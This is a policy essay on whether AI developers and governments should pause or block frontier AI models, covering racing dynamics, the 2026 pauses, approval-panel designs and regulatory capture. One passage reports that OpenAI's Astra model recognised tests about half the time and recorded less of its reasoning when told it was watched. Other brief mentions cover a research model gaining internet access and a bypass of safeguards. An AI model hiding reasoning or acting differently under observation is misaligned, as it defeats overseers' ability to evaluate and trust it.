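
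Such a pause may set the United States back less than people assume, because Chinese developers depend on American progress. They train on American models' outputs, copy methods that have already worked and avoid expensive mistakes. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares this to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. It estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States. Limits on computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Delaying releases might even preserve the lead, since Chinese developers would have less to copy.

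This helps a country that pauses alone more than it helps a company. If Anthropic stops, OpenAI is only a few months away and can keep going without Anthropic's models. Alexander's fear that a careful actor would lose its place is therefore more convincing for a single company than for the United States.

Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, objects to Plan C on moral grounds. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted like that. He argues that Plan C fails this test because every developer can tell itself that it is the good one and must therefore get ahead. In his view, Plan C sounds more thoughtful than openly nationalist calls to win the race but amounts to the same thing.

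Alexander replied that he also wants a negotiated pause, but that if talks fail, the better side shouldn't surrender. He wouldn't ask Ukraine to stop fighting, or one nuclear power to disarm while its enemies kept their weapons. In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) responds with other comparisons. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a militia plans to do so first, then arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that stopped the cartels should then reward the militia.

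The two sets of comparisons differ in where the danger comes from. Ukraine's weapons don't become more likely to destroy Ukraine as it gets closer to winning. In Pace's examples, however, the careful side is building the same dangerous thing as its opponent, so its good intentions help only if it can control what it builds.

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if a careful company builds superintelligence first and 40% if a rival does. If the careful company drops out, the risk is 40%. If it stays and has a 40% chance of winning, the risk falls to 28%. But competing also makes everyone else hurry, and if that adds more than 12 percentage points to the risk, dropping out would have been safer. Now suppose the company has overrated its own carefulness, and the risk if it wins is really 30%. Staying then lowers the risk only to 36%, and hurrying needs to add only 4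 points to cancel the benefit.

Amodei acknowledges this drawback. His strategy is for Anthropic to set an example that draws other companies toward safer practices, and he writes that this works best from the lead, although "being ahead also accelerates the field." According to the notes to Shapira's *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (2026), Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, said more bluntly, "You can't do safety from second place." Amodei is more moderate in his essay, where he allows that the strategy still works to some extent from behind. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead without losing its influence. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* points out that racing to set standards induces other companies to race too, so it is not worth doing if the standards are too low.

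### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in the second half of 2026. OpenAI later reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

Anthropic's delay was longer but narrower. The company postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (Krym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" given how close the companies are. Anthropic continued its smaller research projects, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown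 in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026). It moved dozens of engineers from work on capabilities to safety and security, was moving more than 100 other employees, and planned to extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its security by January.

Because other research continued, the delay may have slowed progress by much less than six weeks. Using his model, Lifland estimates that it would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build a more capable one. Lifland expects that rule to have a larger effect, delaying full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four if Anthropic kept it up.

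Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. Its author still believes that something changed, because Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing documents, where a false statement would carry legal risk. A rival deciding whether to join a pause would want better evidence.

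Anthropic's delay also provides little evidence about whether others would follow. The company would end the delay based on its own security work, not on what its competitors did, so a rival had nothing to gain by joining.

Stopping for safety tests helps only if a bad or unclear result can change what happens next. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. Testers found that about half the time Astra could tell it was in a test. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

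### What companies promise if rivals continue

The leading companies publish safety frameworks that set out the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. Some frameworks make these precautions depend on what rivals do, which makes them less reassuring to those rivals. Rodriguez notes that in 2025 OpenAI added that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. If every company reserved the same right, one careless release could lead them all to lower their standards.

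Anthropic also went back on earlier promises in the third version of its framework, published in 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #160*. In June the company discussed slowing down, but Marcus, in *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development*, reads its statement as a request for the option to pause, an option he thinks the company is unlikely ever to use. *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses a promise to slow down on the condition that every rival does the same, saying Anthropic will never have to keep it.

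Conditional promises should not be dismissed so quickly. When the danger is great enough that nobody wants to break a pause, they are what developers need, provided that several developers make matching promises and can check that the others are keeping theirs. A single company's promise, with no way to check the others, does almost nothing.

OpenAI's 2018 charter commits it to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building human-level AI first. This would end a race without a treaty. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified, and a company that considers itself the most careful may never conclude that one does.

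### What delay costs

A pause could lead to deaths as well as lost market position, if superintelligence would have cured diseases that kill people during the delay. Nick Bostrom, who helped name the unilateralist's curse, makes this case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone now alive will eventually die without an enormous medical advance. Considering only people who already exist, he finds that they should often accept a high risk of catastrophe. In many of his models, the best plan is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

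A simplified version of the calculation shows how much a pause would need to reduce the risk. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose superintelligence would save all of them if it went well, but has a 25% chance of killing everyone. A one-year pause then improves an average living person's chances if it reduces that risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. A ten-year pause would have to reduce it by about 6 points, from 25% to 19%. Even on Bostrom's terms, a pause is worthwhile if people use the time well, but not if safety research stops along with everything else.

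These figures leave out future generations. If everyone dies, the people who might have lived later never will, so even a small reduction in risk can justify a long wait. Bostrom himself argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, on a utilitarian view, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The two papers differ mainly in whose interests they count. Someone who cares about both existing and future people will want a pause of a length between the two answers, but the interests of future people are so large in total that they dominate unless given very little weight.

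The calculation also assumes that development restarts after the pause. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that it might not, because AI progress depends on huge investment that may not return once investors lose confidence. wolajacy thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. If a one-year pause had a 10% chance of becoming permanent, it would have to lower the 25% risk by about 9 percentage points instead of 0.6 to be worthwhile for existing people, because the possibility of never restarting would matter far more than the deaths during the pause.

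Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks that possibility is remote. If superintelligence is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it forever, and Grace compares the worry to a burning man refusing water in case he can never get warm again. The comparison is convincing for a short pause by one or two companies, since their competitors would keep developing the technology and keep investors interested. It is less convincing for a worldwide ban lasting decades, during which engineers would retire, factories would close and governments would get used to controlling the technology. Even so, a later generation could reverse a ban that had gone on too long, unlike an extinction.

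## Giving governments power to block AI models

A company that pauses training can't make its rivals stop. A government that could block a model would hold every developer in its country to the same rule. The Financial Express, an Indian newspaper, argues that caution would then no longer put a company at a disadvantage. This would help against both the unilateralist's curse and the race between developers, at least within one country. But the government could also block a good model by mistake, and no developer could launch it anyway.

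### Who can stop a model today

Many AI laws don't create a veto, because they don't let any official block a model. Some only make developers publish their safety plans and report accidents, and others make them hire an auditor.

| Rule | What it asks of developers | Can officials refuse a model? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 15 days | No |
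| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Much the same, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act | Test the most capable models, reduce their risks and report serious incidents | Not in advance, but they can restrict or withdraw one |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Nothing compulsory, but it offers testing before release | Not on paper |
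| US export controls | Get a license if the Commerce Department demands one | Yes |
| Chinese rules | Register algorithms and undergo a security assessment | Yes, for services offered to the public in China |

The details of the state laws come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act (2024), the European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it if it doesn't comply. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, describes the Chinese rules as a warning that government checkpoints tend to expand.

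Publishing a safety plan doesn't guarantee that a company follows it. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept a separate one of its own. He doubts that disclosure rules would constrain a company determined to game them.

### The block of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invited developers to let the government test their most capable models before release. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a rejected draft allowed up to 90 days for testing, and some in the industry wanted 14. The final order allowed 30. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

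Ten days later, the government blocked two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after officials learned of a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that the Commerce Department most likely used its power to tell a company privately that an export needs a license, as it often had for chips bound for China. The order covered only people who weren't US nationals, including those inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

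*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government then eased its controls, first letting more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos and then lifting the remaining controls on June 30. Anthropic promised to show the government future models before releasing them. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, until the administration cleared a wider launch in July.

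Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the program is now voluntary in name only. Dean Ball, who helped shape the administration's AI policy, agrees in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* that leading developers in practice need the government's explicit approval, regardless of the order's wording.

It is hard to tell whether the June block was a mistake. Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and said other models shared them, but the government didn't publish its order or its reasons. If the danger was real, avoiding it was well worth a delay of two and a half weeks.

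Only the federal government can therefore stop an American model worldwide. The Commission's power covers Europe, China's covers services offered to the public there, and the three state laws add no vetoes. None of the rules in the table requires approval for a training run. A single reviewer doesn't create a reverse curse, but one could arise if several federal departments could each hold a model back. A Chinese developer that publishes its weights doesn't need American approval.

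### What the proposals would add

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that the government be able to block the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The company's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also warned against overly broad powers. Dario Amodei wanted compulsory tests to cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

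Amodei's November proposal would also let the government block training. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, officials could stop a model if its abilities passed a set threshold without matching improvements in its safeguards. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would test the models. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help build its successors.

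In a newsletter on the proposal, Michael Parekh calls this close to a license to train, because an agency could stop a training run even if no harm was imminent. Amodei wants a defined administrative process so that officials can't make arbitrary or secret decisions, as critics say they did in June. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a plan that would also limit how capable AI becomes but would give governments no role in enforcing the limits.

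The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, relies mainly on auditors. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* explains that the largest developers would have to hire independent organizations, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their safety plans are adequate. If a catastrophe was imminent, the government could impose emergency restrictions, subject to review by officials and, to a limited extent, by courts. Representative Josh Gottheimer thinks audits aren't enough and wants the government itself to review the most advanced models.

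The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Under the approval calculation, refusing every system instead of reviewing each one makes sense when even a unanimous panel couldn't provide enough evidence that a system was safe. People who think nobody knows how to test a superintelligence may believe this. But the argument doesn't justify banning weaker systems that reviewers can test, so how well it supports the Act depends largely on how the Act defines a precursor.

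### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, says these plans would create a "DMV for AI," after the American offices where drivers queue for licenses. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his prediction that models would queue for tests, China would win and the result would be "pure regulatory capture," in which the industry controls its regulator.

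In September he added that Anthropic and OpenAI didn't need permission to slow down. "You guys are the frontier," he wrote in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law so they could form a cartel, and of seeking an approval process that would replace *product liability*, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause.

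He is right that either company could stop on its own, but neither can make the other or Google stop. The complaint about liability doesn't apply to Amodei's later proposal, which would keep companies liable even if they followed the new rules. Liability also has limits, since a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

A stronger objection is that the AI industry could capture its regulator. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that an industry usually acquires the regulation that governs it. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* gives the example of Chicago's large meatpackers, who supported federal inspection because it reopened European markets to them. When Congress expanded inspection in 1906, the large packers got taxpayers to fund the inspectors, and their smaller competitors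 had to meet the federal requirements too.

*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that AI rules would burden newcomers in the same way, and perhaps open models most. It also questions the independence of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, because one of METR's funders was co-founded by someone who now works at Anthropic.

The FRONTIER Act would reduce the burden on newcomers because only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need the licensed auditors. But the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam thinks rules aimed only at the largest companies would let those companies write them. He also objects, in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss aligning the officials who could shut it down.

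A regulator captured by incumbents could wrongly block their rivals' models or approve harmful models that the incumbents submit. Politicians could also capture the process. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could secretly favor a company in which his family had invested. It accepts that the government may need a temporary power to restrict models, but wants public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the government's decisions.

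### Fifty sets of rules

Technology companies also object to separate rules in each state. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the states considered 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government by 2035. But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which depends on the group's own assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI.

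In his December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump objected that some state laws regulate beyond state borders and directed federal agencies to challenge laws they consider onerous.

Defenders of state laws reply that Congress has put nothing in their place. In Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025), Representative Ted Lieu calls the patchwork of state laws "not ideal" but thinks states are justified in acting until there is a national standard. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center adds in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that a president has no authority to erase state laws.

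Both sides have a point, but current state laws don't threaten good models much. Once a company has published a safety plan for California, people everywhere can read it, and writing a similar one for New York takes little extra work. Fifty disclosure laws might waste lawyers' time, but none would let a state veto a model.

If ten states could instead each veto a model and judged it as independently as the reviewers in earlier sections, at least one would veto a good model 82.2% of the time. The company might offer the model everywhere except that state. But if it couldn't reliably tell where its users were, one veto could take the model away from everyone, much as the June order did.

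This matters for the federal bill, which would have put the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In November one of its sponsors proposed letting states keep stricter rules instead, and Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum. Congress could let states require more disclosure and more audits but give only one national body the power to block a model. But if that body were captured, no state could stop a dangerous model it had approved.

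### Medicine and science

Even supporters of blocking powers recognize that refusing a model could do harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. As with the drug refusals discussed earlier, a regulator that blocks a model is unlikely to hear from patients whose cures were delayed as a result.

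For a single model, though, the loss is smaller than this suggests. Researchers can usually keep using the previous model during a review, so they lose only the difference between the two. Officials could also give hospitals and laboratories early access, as they did when they let selected American organizations use Mythos. The loss would be much greater if regulators blocked a whole generation of models for years, or if a refusal led investors to abandon the work.

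### Comparing three designs

A government could let one reviewer decide, require several reviewers to agree, or have a panel vote. As an invented example, suppose American developers want to release 100 models in a year. Ninety are good and would each gain the world 10 units, while ten are harmful and would each lose it 300. R, the ratio of expected losses to expected gains, is then about 3.3.

As in the earlier examples, each reviewer is right 84.1% of the time and makes mistakes independently.

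| Design | Harmful models released, out of 10 | Good models blocked, out of 90 | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 10 | 0 | −2,100 |
| One national reviewer | 1.6 | 14.3 | 281 |
| Five reviewers who must all approve | 0.001 | 52.1 | 379 |
| Five reviewers, majority vote | 0.3 | 2.8 | 779 |

Without a review, any one of several companies can launch a harmful model. All three designs take that power away within the country, but they differ in who can block a good model. A single national reviewer can block one alone, and so can any member of a five-member panel if all five must approve. If the panel decides by majority vote, no member can block a model alone.

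The vote's advantage depends on the panel members being independent. If all five relied on the same test and always made the same mistakes, both panels would do no better than the single reviewer, with a gain of 281. Independent reviewers may be hard to find. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* compares this risk to a city where only three firms can inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months, so the shortage delays safe bridges just as a ban would.

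The damage a biased member can do depends on the approval rule. Suppose one of the five has a grudge against a company and always votes no. If all five must approve, that company can't release anything, but under majority vote 87.9% of its good models still pass, down from 96.9%. Now suppose one member is captured and always votes yes. The share of harmful models that pass rises from 3.1% to 12.1% under majority vote, but only from 0.01% to 0.06% under unanimity. If a single reviewer made the decision alone, either bias would determine every outcome. Majority voting is therefore safer than unanimity if the main fear is a vindictive government, while unanimity is safer if the main fear is a captured regulator.

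Trump has considered a ten-member AI safety committee, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, but he hasn't explained how it would work. With the numbers in this example, such a committee should require six approvals. If it required all ten, it would block 82% of good models.

### Appeals, deadlines and conditions

The details of a review can matter more than the number of reviewers. The next table shows the net gain from the same 100 models when each design is changed.

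| Change | One reviewer | All five must approve | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 281 | 379 | 779 |
| Refused models get one appeal to new reviewers | 1 | 598 | 716 |
| A fifth of reviews run late, and those models go ahead | −195 | −117 | 203 |
| A fifth of reviews run late, and those models don't go ahead | 225 | 303 | 623 |
| Smaller models skip the review | 124 | 426 | 507 |
| Approved models start with a limited release | 634 | 341 | 776 |

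**Appeals.** A second hearing rescues many of the good models that a unanimity rule blocks. It also gives harmful models another chance at approval, and with a single reviewer this cuts the net gain from 281 to 1. If the voting panel required four approvals at both hearings, its gain would rise to 854. These figures assume that the appeal judges reassess the model from scratch. A court that checked only whether officials had followed the rules and had evidence for their decision would let through fewer harmful models, and it would still overturn a refusal based on a grudge.

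**Deadlines.** A deadline limits the delay that Sacks fears, but it matters what happens when reviewers miss it. One proposed framework would let developers release a model if government testers didn't finish in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that such a rule would be only as strong as the testing agency's capacity. The testers in that plan couldn't refuse a model even if they finished. The FDA had a similar deadline for new drugs before 1962, but it could object to a drug before time ran out. In the example, releasing late models cuts the majority panel's gain from 779 to 203, while holding them back cuts it only to 623. Holding them back is safer here, but it lets officials refuse a model by doing nothing.

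Anthropic's June proposal would cover only large developers that use more than 10^25 calculations to train a model, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Suppose a size limit like this exempts 60 of the 90 good models and one of the ten harmful ones. The unanimous panel improves, because it would have blocked most of those good models, but the majority panel gets worse, because it would probably have caught the harmful one. If the limit exempted no harmful models, the gains would be 376, 726 and 798, so all three designs would improve.

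Computing power and revenue are easy to measure but are only rough signs of danger. Amodei's November thresholds are based on what a model can do, which is a more direct sign, but officials can't apply them until someone has tested the model.

Suppose approval is conditional, and each approved model first goes to a limited group through the developer's own servers. A good model loses a tenth of its value from the delay, and a harmful one does a tenth of its damage before officials withdraw it. The single reviewer's gain then more than doubles, from 281 to 634, because most of its mistaken approvals do much less damage. The majority panel makes few such mistakes, so the delay to good models slightly outweighs the benefit, and the panel's gain falls from 779 to 776. The unanimous panel makes almost none, so its gain falls by more. The trial doesn't limit the damage if the developer publishes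 the weights while it is running, or if the harm appears only after it ends.

### When the model comes from another country

A refusal at home matters less if the same model can be released elsewhere. Suppose every refused model moves to a second country with one independent reviewer, and a release there affects the whole world. The gain falls to 1 unit with a single reviewer at home and to 341 with either panel. Unanimity and a vote at home give the same result because most of the harmful releases happen abroad. If the second country reviews nothing, all 100 models come out and the world loses 2,100 units, the same as with no review.

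Even if developers stay, users can switch to models made elsewhere. After the June block, Marcus predicted in *What Washington must do* that people in other countries would turn to their own companies' models, or to Chinese ones, rather than depend on American models that could vanish without warning. An arbitrary refusal could therefore shift development to places where the American government has less influence.

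Amodei proposes keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China so that American companies have time to be careful. This could make a government's decision to block a model effective for longer, but Lifland thinks the United States would probably also need an agreement with China, because he expects the safety work to take longer than any American lead would last.

Such an agreement would be hard to check. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. A data center training a more powerful model looks much the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Inspectors inside a company could tell the difference, but a foreign government would have to let them in.

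Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil, along with EU members, use their combined markets as leverage. Companies would have to pass safety tests and independent audits before selling AI in any of these countries, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). A joint decision would count as one review. If six countries instead judged each model independently, at least one would refuse a good model 64.5% of the time.

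The plan could influence American companies that want customers in those countries. It would have less effect on a developer that gives its weights away, because people could download the model without their governments' approval.
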